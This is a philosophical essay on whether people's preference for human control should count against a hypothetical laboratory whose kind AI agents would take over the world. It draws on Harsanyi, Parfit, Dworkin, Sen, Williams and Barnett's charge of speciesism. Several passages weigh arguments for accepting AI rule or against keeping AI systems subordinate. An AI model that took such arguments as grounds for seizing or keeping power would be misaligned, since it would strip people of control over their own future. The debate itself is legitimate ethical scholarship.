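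For human control, we could vary the share of society's important decisions that AI systems make. We can ask someone who opposes a larger share whether she would like a smaller one, with humans taking back the screening of job applications, for example. If she would, she passes the test. Bostrom and Ord say the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass for a similar reason, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. Someone who opposes a larger share but thinks today's is exactly right needs to explain why.

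But many people who want human control probably don't care much about the share. They care about who can overrule whom, and on that scale humans are still near the top. If someone wants as much of a thing as possible and has nearly all of it, her satisfaction is no coincidence. Bostrom and Ord also allow other defences of the status quo, including the burdens of transition and the risk of large losses. They concede that their test is less decisive for very large changes, and a takeover would be one. The laboratory's assurances remove much of the risk in its own case, so its opponents can't rely on the defence from risk.

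A second version of the test can separate attachment to humans from attachment to the familiar. In the original example, a poison in the water is about to dull everyone's mind, and people use a permanent gene therapy to offset the damage. When the poison later disappears, nobody would put the poison back to stop people becoming cleverer. Bostrom and Ord infer that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

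A version for human control could start with an illness that impairs the judgement of a country's officials. The country puts AI systems in charge, and they govern exactly as well as healthy officials did. Forty years later the illness is gone. Someone who prefers whatever is in place would keep the AI systems, while someone with a final preference for human rule would want human officials back, even though they would govern no better. If most people who oppose AI rule today would keep the AI systems in this case, habit probably explains much of their opposition.

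Panickssery does not seem to be defending the status quo. Bostrom and Ord imagined a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen music or literature, and a successionist might say that humans are now in the same position. Panickssery accepts that kind of change if it is gradual, with each generation growing out of the last and endorsing the next. She contrasts it with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She objects to being replaced as the chimpanzees are, but this objection would allow her descendants to become almost unrecognisable.

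Even a preference that fails the test may keep some weight. Bostrom and Ord describe another experiment, in which researchers randomly gave students a mug or a bar of chocolate and then offered to exchange it. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may simply have become attached to their gifts, which needn't be irrational. They set this possibility aside because they are interested in errors of ethical judgement, and making such a judgement takes more than reporting what one likes. But they add that anyone making one must count other people's emotional reactions among the consequences.

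That concession helps the control preference. An ethicist who judges human rule better only because she is used to it has made a mistake, but she still has to weigh the public's attachment to human rule, even if it comes from the same habit. Similarly, replacing a student's mug with chocolate goes against what the student wants, even though she would have wanted to keep the chocolate had she received it first. However, people tend to overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last, so the public may be wrong to expect decades of resentment under AI rule.

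### Correcting a preference

Misinformed preferences are harder to defend. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B, though only medicine A would help him. Giving him B would satisfy his actual preference and leave him ill. Harsanyi thought it absurd that people should have the same obligation to satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. He therefore counted only the preferences a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. (He also excluded sadistic and other antisocial preferences, however well informed.)

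Other philosophers idealise preferences differently. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying it and of not satisfying it. Harsanyi objected that an addict's craving might survive this even if the addict had concluded he would be better off without it. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. This avoids some odd results, since someone who already knew every fact would not want to look anything up, but might still want her less informed self to visit a library.

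None of these views requires a reason for every final preference. If someone knows the facts, has thought carefully and still wants humans in charge, her preference can count even if she can't justify it further. Informed-desire theorists therefore have grounds to reject the second premise for misinformed preferences and to accept it for many unexplained ones.

Suppose Ruth opposes AI rule because she believes that AI systems feel nothing and would be cruel. How many years out of a hundred she would give up to have humans govern depends on these beliefs.

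| What Ruth believes about AI rulers | Years she would give up |
|---|---|
| They are cruel and feel nothing | 30 |
| They are kind and feel nothing | 8 |
| They are cruel and have feelings | 35 |
| They are kind and have feelings | 2 |

If Ruth learns that the AI systems would be kind, her answer falls from 30 years to 8. She no longer fears for herself, but she dislikes the idea of rulers who can't know what it is like to lose a child, and of distant planets full of machines that enjoy nothing. If she then learns that the systems do have feelings, her answer falls to 2. She can't explain these last two years; she just wants humans to be in charge.

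Ruth's intermediate answers depend on the order in which her beliefs are corrected. Had she first learned that the AI systems have feelings, while still believing them cruel, her answer would have risen to 35, because rulers with feelings might enjoy their cruelty. So no fixed part of her preference can be attributed to each belief. On Harsanyi's view, what counts is her answer after all the corrections. Another person might end up at zero, and then the premise would give the laboratory no reason to hold back on that person's account.

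Ruth may once have wanted human rule only for safety. Harsanyi described how people come to value for their own sake things they first valued as means. An engineering student, for example, may learn mathematics as a tool and grow to love it. Harsanyi thought this process could make life more meaningful, but could also lead people to give money or status an importance they would reject if better informed. The preference behind Ruth's two years could be of either kind. To help tell which, she can ask whether she is glad to have it once she sees where it came from.

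The example also assumes that somebody knows the truth about AI rulers. In the laboratory's case the facts are stipulated, but in reality nobody knows whether such systems would be kind, or whether they would feel anything. Harsanyi's way of dealing with an uncertain future was to list the likely scenarios and give each the probability that the best available information supports. Suppose that information supports a one-in-five chance of cruelty and, independently, an even chance of feelings. If Ruth weighs risks by simple averaging, she would give up

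0.1 × 30 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 35 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.5 years.

That is more than five times what remains once all the facts are known, and it isn't mistaken. Idealising Ruth's preference removes her false certainty that AI systems would be cruel, but leaves her reasonable fear that they might be.

### Who may call a preference mistaken

Harsanyi saw that outsiders have no direct access to the truth either. They can judge Ruth's informed preferences only by the best information they have, so two outsiders with different information may disagree about what she would want. Ruth will see no gap between her informed and actual preferences, because she uses the same information for both. A laboratory that is sure its agents are kind will naturally conclude that an informed public would welcome them, and it stands to make a great deal of money if that conclusion is right.

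Harsanyi suggested two ways to find out what an uninformed person would want if she were informed. The first is to look for an option that serves her existing aims better and has no significant drawbacks, as medicine A does for Ron. The second is to look at what knowledgeable people want. In Bryson Gillette's survey, concern about AI replacing human decision-making was more common among those who knew most about AI than among those who knew least. This is some evidence that opposition doesn't come only from ignorance, though people who know what AI can do today may not know how it would govern.

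The simplest method is to tell people the facts and ask them again. In the imaginary case, the laboratory does this and the public believes it. The seven in ten are therefore not misinformed about how the agents would turn out, so anyone who wants to discount their preference needs another reason.

Longer reflection might still change their minds. One participant in the discussion of Panickssery's essay found it plausible that most humans would endorse some form of successionism after reflecting. Another said he had changed since 2010 in ways that would have horrified his younger self, but that he now fully endorsed those changes and expected more like them. The possibility of such changes makes idealisation less reliable the further it goes. It is easy to say what Ron would want if he knew one more fact about his medicine. It is much harder to say what Ruth would want after decades of thinking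 about AI rule, or why she should defer now to the person she would become, whom she might find appalling.

Whether discounting a preference is paternalistic depends on what is wrong with the preference. Correcting Ruth's belief about cruelty helps her pursue her own aims, but dismissing her last two years because she can't explain them replaces her aims with other people's. Harsanyi thought it morally unacceptable to make a competent adult live by other people's values.

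He also distinguished forcing people not to harm themselves from refusing to help them do it. He thought force was justified only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to bystanders, but nobody has to buy an alcoholic another drink. A laboratory that goes ahead because the public would agree if it knew more is doing more than withholding help. It is like a doctor who injects Ron with medicine A while Ron is asking for B. Ron would get what he would want if he knew the facts, but the doctor may still have to respect his refusal, even if it is unreasonable.

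## Preferences about other people's lives and about times after one's death

Ron can refuse medicine A because it would go into his own arm, but much of what the laboratory's opponents want concerns other people, including people who aren't born yet. Suppose the agents would take over in thirty years. Ruth is forty, so she would spend her old age under their rule. Her neighbour Walter is eighty-five and expects to die long before the takeover, but he opposes the agents as firmly as she does. The laboratory could tell him that who governs in thirty years is none of his business.

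The control preference can concern the holder's own lifetime, the time after their death, or both. Ruth doesn't want AI systems to make laws that she will have to obey, and she also wants humans to stay in charge after she dies. Walter only has the preference about the time after his death. That preference covers nearly all of the time at stake, since AI systems might rule for thousands of years.

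### The stranger who recovers

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to live. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. If a person's life goes better whenever any of his desires comes true, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory that implies it.

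A narrower theory, which Parfit called the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. It can still count events that a person never discovers, such as a friend's deception. Under this theory, the recovery fails to benefit Parfit because it isn't part of his life, not because he is unaware of it.

People might try to avoid this by describing the desire differently. Parfit considered an exile who has lost all contact with his children and says he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well. Parfit thought this desire was about the children, so if an avalanche kills one of them and the exile never hears of it, his own life goes no worse. He compared this to a man cutting his cheek while shaving today. It becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut one more cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Walter might similarly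 say he wants to have belonged to a species that never lost control of its future, but a takeover after his death would change him about as little as the shaving cut changes Confucius.

Ruth's wish about her own lifetime is different, because AI systems that set her pension, judge her lawsuits and decide whether a motorway goes through her street would be governing her life. The Success Theory can count her wish even if the systems take power so quietly that she never notices. But it wouldn't count everything she wants for the years before she dies. Her wish that humans keep governing a country she will never visit is more like the wish that the stranger recover.

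Some desires about distant events pass the test because the person has spent part of their life trying to fulfill them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that one of his strongest desires was that Venice never be destroyed. On the Success Theory, a flood that destroyed Venice after his death would not make his life worse. But if he had worked for fifty years to save the city, the flood would mean that his life's work had been in vain, and his life would have gone worse than people had thought.

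A researcher who spends her career trying to keep AI systems under human control is like the man who worked to save Venice. On this theory, a takeover would make her life less successful even if it came after her death, while Walter, who has only read about the subject in the newspaper, would lose nothing. The theory might also cover a veteran who fought for his country's independence, or a woman who spent decades building up a town's council, though it is less clear that an AI government would undo what they achieved. Even including them, the harm would fall on a much smaller group than the seven in ten.

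### Whether death cancels a preference

On the Success Theory, it makes no difference whether the researcher is alive when her work fails. Parfit argued for this with another version of the exile example, in which the man tried hard to be a good parent but his mistakes ruin his children's lives. This is bad for him even though he never learns of it, because he failed at one of the things he cared about most. If the children's lives go wrong only after he has died, his death just guarantees that he won't find out, so anyone who thinks his ignorance is irrelevant has no reason to think his death matters.

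Parfit is more cautious in the main text of *Reasons and Persons* than in the appendix. He wrote that the claim about Venice "seems defensible, but so does its denial". He suspected that people who deny it unknowingly rely on hedonism, since they seem to assume that nothing can be bad for someone unless it affects that person's experiences.

Only some preferences lapse when nobody is left to hold them. In Parfit's example, a person may want to swim when the moon rises, but only on condition that he still feels like it then. Other preferences have no such condition. Parfit also imagines that a woman on a train tells him about her ambitions and he comes to want very much that she succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. A wish about what happens after one's death can't depend on still having the wish at the time, at least for someone who expects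 no afterlife. Walter wants human rule even though he knows he won't be there to want it.

Preferences also end when people change their minds. Parfit imagined paying into a fund for Venice for fifty years, then getting caught up in a new passion and no longer caring about the city. He thought that a person who has given up a desire because he now rejects the values behind it can reasonably ignore it. If a takeover is thirty years away and most of today's opponents come to approve of AI rule before then, their old opposition will presumably count for little. Walter will have died without changing his mind, so his opposition would still count if the wishes of the dead do.

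Parfit made an exception for changes of mind that the person regards as a corruption. If AI systems had manipulated the public into dropping its opposition, that opposition might still count morally. But successfully manipulated people probably wouldn't regard their change of mind as a corruption.

### A reason without a victim

The stranger's recovery counts against the claim that frustrating Walter's preference harms him, but not against the claim that frustrating it matters morally even if nobody is worse off. Parfit was asking what makes a life go well for the person living it, and someone can have a reason to do what Walter wanted even if it wouldn't benefit him. The argument against creating the agents needs only the claim about what matters morally. Harm to Walter would, however, give him a complaint against the laboratory. Without that harm, the frustration of his wish is more like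 the loss of a rare orchid, which may be a pity but wrongs no one.

Deathbed wishes seem to support the view that a preference can matter even when ignoring it harms no one. A dying woman asks her brother to scatter her ashes at sea, but after the funeral he puts them in the bin. Many people would say he did something wrong, including people who think that nothing can harm the dead. Courts also enforce wills after the people who made them can no longer benefit.

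But these practices have other explanations. The brother may have made a promise. Enforcing wills lets people plan with confidence while they are alive, and it protects living heirs. To test whether a dead person's wish alone gives anyone a reason to respect it, we need a case without those features. Suppose a man clearing an empty house finds some letters and a note from the dead owner, who has no surviving relatives, asking that nobody read them. He has made no promise, and nobody would ever know if he read the letters, but the note still seems to give him some reason not to.

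But the letters belonged to the owner and were about her. If the note had asked the town to keep its shops closed on Sundays for ever, the man would hardly think the shopkeepers had a reason to obey. Similarly, wills dispose of what belonged to the people who made them, and common-law countries have traditionally limited how long a will can tie up property. Walter doesn't own the government of the next thousand years, so he can't leave it to anyone. He could answer that the laboratory has no right to give it away either, but that objection is about the laboratory's authority and would be just as strong if Walter had no preference at all.

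The analogy with wills therefore supports giving weight to dead people's wishes about their own affairs, but it offers much less support for giving weight to their wishes about how other people should live.

### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that preferences about other people's affairs shouldn't count in such sums even while their holders are alive. In a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books, he distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. He mainly had racial segregation in mind, but he meant the distinction to apply to kindly preferences as well as hostile ones.

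One of his examples is a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both. Some residents who don't swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Suppose the town has 100 residents whose preferences are all equally strong.

| | For the pool | For the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Would use it themselves | 25 | 30 |
| Would use neither, but admire athletes | 45 | 0 |
| All residents | 70 | 30 |

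The theatre wins by 30 to 25 if the town counts only personal preferences, but the pool wins by 70 to 30 if it counts all preferences. Each swimmer then benefits from her own preference and from those of neighbours who want her to have a pool. In effect, the 25 swimmers have 2.8 votes each, while the theatregoers have one each. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

The label is open to dispute. The 45 admirers are people too, and the total of 70 counts each of them once. Leaving them out makes them count for nothing, which is hard to square with the rule that everyone should count for one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this objection to Dworkin. Dworkin's other complaint doesn't depend on the arithmetic. He objected that the theatregoers lose because their neighbours care more about other people than about them. He thought a person's chance of getting what she wants should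 depend on how much she wants it and how many others want it for themselves, not on how much the rest of the town respects or likes her way of life.

The public in the laboratory example could divide in the same proportions. Suppose that of every 100 people, 30 support the agents because they want the new medicines for themselves. Of the 70 opponents, 25 are like Ruth and object to living under AI rule, while 45 are like Walter and expect to die before it begins. The laboratory loses by 70 to 30 if external preferences count, but wins by 30 to 25 if they don't. Whether most of the opposition counts would then depend on people's ages and on how soon the takeover is likely to come.

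Dworkin admitted that personal and external preferences can be too entangled for anyone to separate in practice. Ruth's wish not to live under AI rule looks personal, but it may depend on a low opinion of AI systems in general. If it does, Dworkin would treat it as he treats a white student's wish for white classmates, which is a wish about the student's own company but feeds on contempt for others. (Whether the two really are alike depends on how far the comparison with racial prejudice holds.)

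A common objection to Dworkin is that his rule would also exclude generosity. It seems odd to disregard a wish that hungry strangers get enough to eat. Legal scholars, including Chang (2000) in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, sometimes describe such rules as "laundering" preferences. Michael Winger, one of Dworkin's readers, argued in a letter that the case for welfare programmes and charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books that July. He didn't think external preferences were bad in themselves, and he noted that nobody could be a liberal without having some. But he thought a welfare programme should be justified by the personal preferences it satisfies or by an argument that it is fair, and that its popularity "cannot add to or detract from those merits".

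The answer works well for hunger. Hungry people want food for themselves, so the case for feeding them is nearly as strong if we ignore other people's wish that they be fed. The answer works less well when no one has a personal preference to replace the external one. If people want a remote species of beetle to survive but will never see it, a sum of their personal preferences includes nothing in favour of saving it. Dworkin could say that the beetle's survival is valuable and that officials should argue for it on that basis. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that what people want matters in itself, because the town would then have no reason to ask its residents about the beetle except to learn whether they had noticed an argument the officials had missed.

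Applied to human rule, Dworkin's answer implies that an unjustified preference doesn't count at all. He would tell Walter to explain why human government is better. Any explanation Walter had would have the same force whether seven people in ten agreed with it or none did, and if he had none, the seven in ten would add nothing. But Dworkin was writing about when a government can justify putting some citizens at a disadvantage, and the reason against creating the agents is only a pro tanto one. It seems too strong to say that a wish that most of the public shares, and that shows no disrespect to anyone, gives a laboratory no reason at all. Still, Dworkin seems right that the wish shouldn't settle the matter just because many people share it, when the people who lose by it are patients who want to live.

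People alive in the distant future will have their own personal preferences about it. If they have grown up under kind and competent AI rulers, they may be perfectly content with them. If we then count their wishes about their own government but ignore Walter's wishes about it, the part of the sum that concerns later centuries could shift in the laboratory's favour.

### Two readers and one book

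Preferences about other people's affairs can also conflict with those people's liberty. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed this with an example of two men, Lewd and Prude, and a pornographic book. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy it even more if Prude had to read it instead. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. According to G. A. Cohen's summary, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Prude sees less danger in reading the book himself than in Lewd reading it.

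There are three possible outcomes, and Sen asked how society should rank them.

- Lewd should be free to choose between reading the book and leaving it unread. He would read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
- Prude should have the same freedom. He would leave it unread, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
- Both men prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd. If society follows preferences that everyone shares, "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

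The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. The rule about shared preferences is the Pareto principle, which economists often treat as uncontroversial. Sen proved that no way of ranking outcomes can avoid such circles if it must work for every possible set of preferences, obey the Pareto principle, and let at least two people each settle one choice of their own. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can return even if the theory allows people to understand and describe the same events differently.

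The same problem arises for AI rule if the readers become two countries and the book becomes an AI government that only one of them can have. Eastland wants the AI government, but would rather see it imposed on Westland, which it considers backward. Westland wants no AI government anywhere, but would rather take it and watch it closely than let the enthusiasts in Eastland have it. Both countries therefore prefer that Westland have it rather than Eastland, even though Westland would choose not to have it if deciding only for itself. The problem comes from what each country wants for the other. If only their preferences about themselves counted, Eastland would get its AI government and Westland would stay as it is.

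Ruth's wish about who governs her causes no such conflict as long as the AI government stays in Eastland, but a world takeover would extend beyond it. The laboratory's founders might claim the liberty to build what they like, but creating a government for everybody else is hardly a personal matter like Sen's examples of reading a book, wearing a dress or expressing a view.

Walter's preference may conflict with the liberty of people in later centuries. Suppose humans in 2200 want to hand over power to AI systems and no one else objects. If they have the right to decide how they are governed, Walter's preference shouldn't stop them. His preference also seems to conflict with itself, because he wants humans to decide how the future goes, and these humans have decided. He would have to say whether he wants later humans to be free to choose their rulers or to keep ruling even if they don't want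 to.

For now the two wishes favour the same policy. Humans who stay in charge can still create the agents later, but once the laboratory's agents are in power nobody can remove them. A wish that later people keep this choice is a preference about other people's lives, but unlike Prude's, it doesn't meddle in them, because it leaves the decision to those people.

Sen's theorem also doesn't show that preferences about other people have no weight. The circle appears because, under the Pareto principle, a shared preference always settles the ranking. In the argument against creating the agents, preferences have only pro tanto weight, so liberty can outweigh them when the two conflict. In a 1971 reply to critics, Sen warned against the opposite mistake. The economists Hillinger and Lapham had held that there is no general presumption in favour of a person's freedom once his choices affect other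 people's welfare. Sen answered that such a liberalism, which he called an "empty box", would protect people only as long as nobody objected to what they were doing.

### What the living have at stake

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a reason to doubt that Walter's wish is about strangers, as it has seemed so far. Scheffler used "the afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death. He asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but humans can no longer have children.

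Scheffler conjectured that people in these scenarios would lose interest in much of what they now do. A scientist might see little point in starting research on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop, and a campaigner might give up trying to reform prisons. People might also lose interest in activities with no obvious link to the future, such as writing novels or studying history. If he is right, much of what people value in their own lives depends on other people, including strangers, living after them.

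This weakens the objection that Walter's preference has nothing to do with his own life. Suppose he has spent his retirement restoring the town's archive. If he learns that nobody will ever read it, he loses something while he is alive, and even a hedonist could count this loss if it made him miserable. The loss could also count under the Success Theory, because he has given years of work to the archive and wants it to be useful.

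Scheffler's argument bears mainly on the wish that humanity continue, and is harder to extend to the wish that humans rule. His scenarios remove the people who would come after us, whereas the laboratory's future has many people who can visit the archive, benefit from the cancer treatment and read the novels. AI systems might do the cancer research better, which could make the scientist's own work feel pointless, but that would also be true of very capable AI systems that took orders from humans.

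It does apply to some projects that need human successors with power. A judge may spend thirty years developing a body of law, hoping that later judges will extend it. A campaigner for democracy in a dictatorship may carry on because she thinks there will eventually be an election, even though she expects to die before the first one. If they learn that AI systems will decide these matters from 2056 onwards, they may lose heart now, even if the systems would decide well. Pollsters could ask people how many of their own projects are like this. Walter's archive probably isn't such a project, since it needs readers but they don't have to be in charge.

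## The comparison with racial and other prejudice

Suppose a segregationist has spent thirty years keeping black citizens out of office. He too would lose heart if he learned that they will govern his town from 2056, and thousands of his neighbours may feel the same. Hardly anyone thinks this gives the town even a weak reason to keep black candidates off the ballot. Why, then, should a majority's wish that AI systems never hold power carry any moral weight, if the same wish about another race carries none?

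The objection challenges the premise that unjustified preferences count. A defender of the premise could say that the segregationists' wish counts a little, but that the rights of black citizens easily outweigh it. But then whether those rights prevail would depend on how many segregationists there are.

### Why outweighing is not enough

Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, made this point with an example that Chang retells. Most citizens of a country strongly dislike even knowing that a small minority lives among them, and someone proposes removing the minority. A utilitarian calculation might favour the proposal if the minority is small enough and the prejudice severe enough. R. M. Hare, himself a utilitarian, accepted the implication. He wrote that a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved. He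 added that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense, and that such fantastic cases are no test of a moral theory.

Chang answered that nobody needs an especially intense desire, because large numbers have the same effect. If removal harms each victim by *h* and gives each prejudiced citizen a satisfaction worth *b*, then with *m* victims and *n* prejudiced citizens, the total satisfaction exceeds the total harm whenever *nb* > *mh*, or *n*/*m* > *h*/*b*. Even if each victim loses 10,000 times as much as each prejudiced citizen gains, the satisfaction of six million prejudiced citizens outweighs the harm to a minority of 500, because there are 12,000 prejudiced citizens for every victim.

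The case for human rule relies on the same kind of sum if it adds up the month of life that each of billions of people might give up to keep humans in charge, whatever their reasons. Anyone who uses that sum must either accept Hare's conclusion or find a principle that excludes the segregationists' wish but not the preference for human control.

### Barnett's charge of speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and Barnett extends the charge to discrimination based on what a mind is made of. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argued that future AI systems will quite likely matter morally, and that people shouldn't discriminate against them for running on silicon rather than carbon, or for coming from deep learning rather than natural selection. In his view, anyone who would deny these systems the freedom to pursue their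 own goals needs an ethical reason beyond the fact that they aren't human.

In an earlier post on delaying AI, Barnett accused people who equate an AI takeover with an asteroid strike of valuing humanity as an abstract category, over and above the people in it. In the comments he likened them to a nationalist who cares more about the survival of his nation than about the welfare of its inhabitants. Barnett is himself partial to his family, his friends and many other people now alive. But he tries to be impartial about those who don't exist yet, and he gives future humans no special importance over future AI systems.

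He also proposed testing the standard arguments for human control by replacing "human values" with "North American values" and checking whether they then seem to favour an arbitrary group. It would sound parochial to argue that the future will go badly if other people run it, because they won't care about the same things as North Americans.

The result of the test depends on what the North Americans want to control. Few people will object if they want to decide how North America is governed. But a demand to decide how the whole future goes is outrageous, because billions of other people have an equal claim. When humans say that humans should decide, there may not yet be anyone else with such a claim, so the substitution may introduce competing claims. The test would be fairer once the laboratory had switched on its agents, because they might have a claim too.

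Barnett's comparison with human generations doesn't have this problem, because future humans don't exist yet either. He coined the word "shumanity" for everyone now alive, as distinct from humanity, meaning everyone who could ever live. Shumanity will die out whatever happens with AI, and he argued that the particular values of its members will disappear with it. He thought it isn't obvious, from an impartial point of view, that replacement by AI systems would be much worse than replacement by future humans. He didn't think either outcome was fine, since everyone now alive dies in both.

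Besides pointing to shared genes and culture, a critic replied that the living have obligations to the next generation. They have inherited contracts and other arrangements that extend beyond their own time, and they have no right to trade away their successors' influence to AI systems. (The critic thought that people owe far less to humans in the very distant future.)

A defender of the control preference can answer more simply that most people are content for the next generation to take over, and many have children partly in that hope, so ordinary succession satisfies a preference that AI rule would frustrate. But the segregationist can likewise say that he wants the next generation of white people to run his town. Preferring one's own descendants is common and often harmless, but appealing to that preference can't show that the control preference differs from his.

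Barnett's opponents have also made comparisons with racism. In the discussion of his reflection, a critic used the term "Nazi-style" for the view that human extinction might be fine if it led to higher total utility. On that view, genocide would be acceptable as long as the replacements were happier or more numerous. Barnett denied holding this view and said that the deaths of eight billion people would be horrifying, though not as bad as the end of all civilisation. The laboratory's agents kill nobody, so a person could welcome their rule without accepting anything like the view the critic attacked.

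### Which preferences to leave out

Sen compared two policies that benefit one person at another's expense. In one, a government gives some of a rich person's wealth to someone poorer. In the other, it lets the second person torture the first for pleasure. Sen stipulated that each person ends up with the same utility under either policy, so a theory that considers only utility has to treat the policies alike.

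Goodin (2010) made a similar complaint in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986. He argued that if we judge only by utility, we can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism. He thought some preferences are so perverse that we owe them no respect.

Excluding perverse preferences before adding up the rest deals with the sadist, but we still have to decide which other preferences are perverse, and the strength of a preference doesn't settle that. Chang would exclude racist preferences as well as malicious ones. That rule covers the segregationist by explicitly naming racism, so it doesn't settle whether a preference for human rule is enough like racism to be excluded too.

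Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he based moral duties on goodwill towards other people, and he thought that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He left out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but still counted a malicious person's other preferences. Ruth's wish for human rule would pass this test, since what remains of it once her beliefs are corrected involves no ill will towards AI rulers.

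But a segregationist's preference could pass this test too. Suppose he holds no grudge against black people, hopes they live long and comfortable lives, and simply wants white people in office. To exclude that preference, Harsanyi would need his broader rule against external preferences, which would also exclude Walter's wish and much of what Ruth wants.

John Rawls's test rules out the calm segregationist's preference but not Walter's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls held that interests have no value if satisfying them requires injustice. If someone enjoys seeing others with less liberty, he has no claim to that enjoyment, however intense, because principles of justice limit which satisfactions count. The segregationist's wish to keep black citizens out of office has no value, however politely he expresses it, because satisfying it would deny them an equal right to stand.

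Whether the control preference passes this test depends on what people would have to do to satisfy it. If the laboratory never creates its agents, it denies none of them the right to stand for office. If it creates them and they are entitled to equal political rights, permanently barring them from power would be unjust, and the wish to do so would have no value. The same preference could therefore count against creating the agents but not in favor of keeping them subordinate afterwards. Anyone who applies Rawls's test has to settle separately whether justice covers AI systems.

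A more radical reply is to exclude no preferences at all. One commenter on Barnett's post argued that preference utilitarians recognise no fundamentally immoral speciesist preferences, because preferences "just are what they are". Preference utilitarianism is impartial about who holds a preference, but it doesn't restrict what the preference may be about. A preference utilitarian can therefore give an AI system's wishes the same weight as a human's and still count a human's wish that AI systems not rule.

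This reply should trouble Barnett, who describes his moral framework as heavily influenced by preference utilitarianism. He can argue that other preferences outweigh the control preference, but preference utilitarianism gives him no grounds for dismissing it as speciesist. But the segregationists' wish must then count too, and six million segregationists could outweigh the minority of 500. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs something like Rawls's test, and must then show that the control preference passes it.

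### Loyalty to humanity

Williams, who had objected to counting the majority's prejudice, also defended what critics call speciesism. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argued that people who favour humans needn't think that humans matter more from the universe's point of view, because the universe has no point of view. He found it hardly surprising that humans matter more *to us*. According to *Science and Speciesism*, only a minority of ethicists have explicitly defended some version of speciesism.

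His main opponent was Peter Singer, who held that killing a person is especially serious because of properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asked why these properties should be morally relevant when being human isn't. If the answer is that we value them, we value humanity too. Barnett concedes part of this. He told a commenter that utilitarianism is also arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view, though he considers it a standard theory and thinks it gives no weight to species.

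Williams also doubted that a fully impartial point of view could correct human bias. Some utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who did this would find it unbearable and would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Julian Savulescu objected that an ideal observer would also take happiness into account. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replied that so much suffering might torment a sane and decent observer too badly for the happiness to be much consolation. Even if Grau is right, an impartial judge can compare people's interests without feeling all their pain, as a court does when it divides an estate.

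Williams thought that racism and loyalty to humanity work differently. He argued that few racists treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason, and that when they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character that helped keep them in power. By contrast, people who hear that there are human beings in a burning building send help without needing to know more about them. Savulescu objected that racists could use race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau answered that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, and had said that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. This is a fair defence of Williams, but it doesn't answer the comparison with race, since avoiding false theories about intelligence doesn't make the calm segregationist's wish any more acceptable.

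Grau is more helpful on what people mean by "human". Savulescu imagined discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon. People probably wouldn't mind much, and he concluded that species membership doesn't matter to them. Grau thought the example shows only that the biologist's concept of a species doesn't matter, because the everyday concept of a human being includes the silicon people. If Grau is right, Barnett's complaint about silicon and carbon doesn't apply to many people who want humans in charge. They could accept a woman they had known since school as their leader even after learning that she was made of silicon, but they might still refuse to be governed by the laboratory's agents, who didn't grow up among people.

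The case of Williams's that is closest to the laboratory's involves aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that they need to run those societies themselves. They will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and, where necessary, of some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams argued that the resisters would appeal to an ethical idea that people already have, loyalty to their own species. People seldom need to mention this loyalty because no other species on Earth could make the same appeal. According to Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), he thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

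A segregationist can put the same question to his white neighbours. In the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a critic asks which group loyalties are acceptable, and why partiality that departs from equality wouldn't always need a justification. Williams knew that group loyalty often comes with coercion and lies. He also observed that critically minded people tend to oppose it in dominant groups and accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, though he didn't try to explain why.

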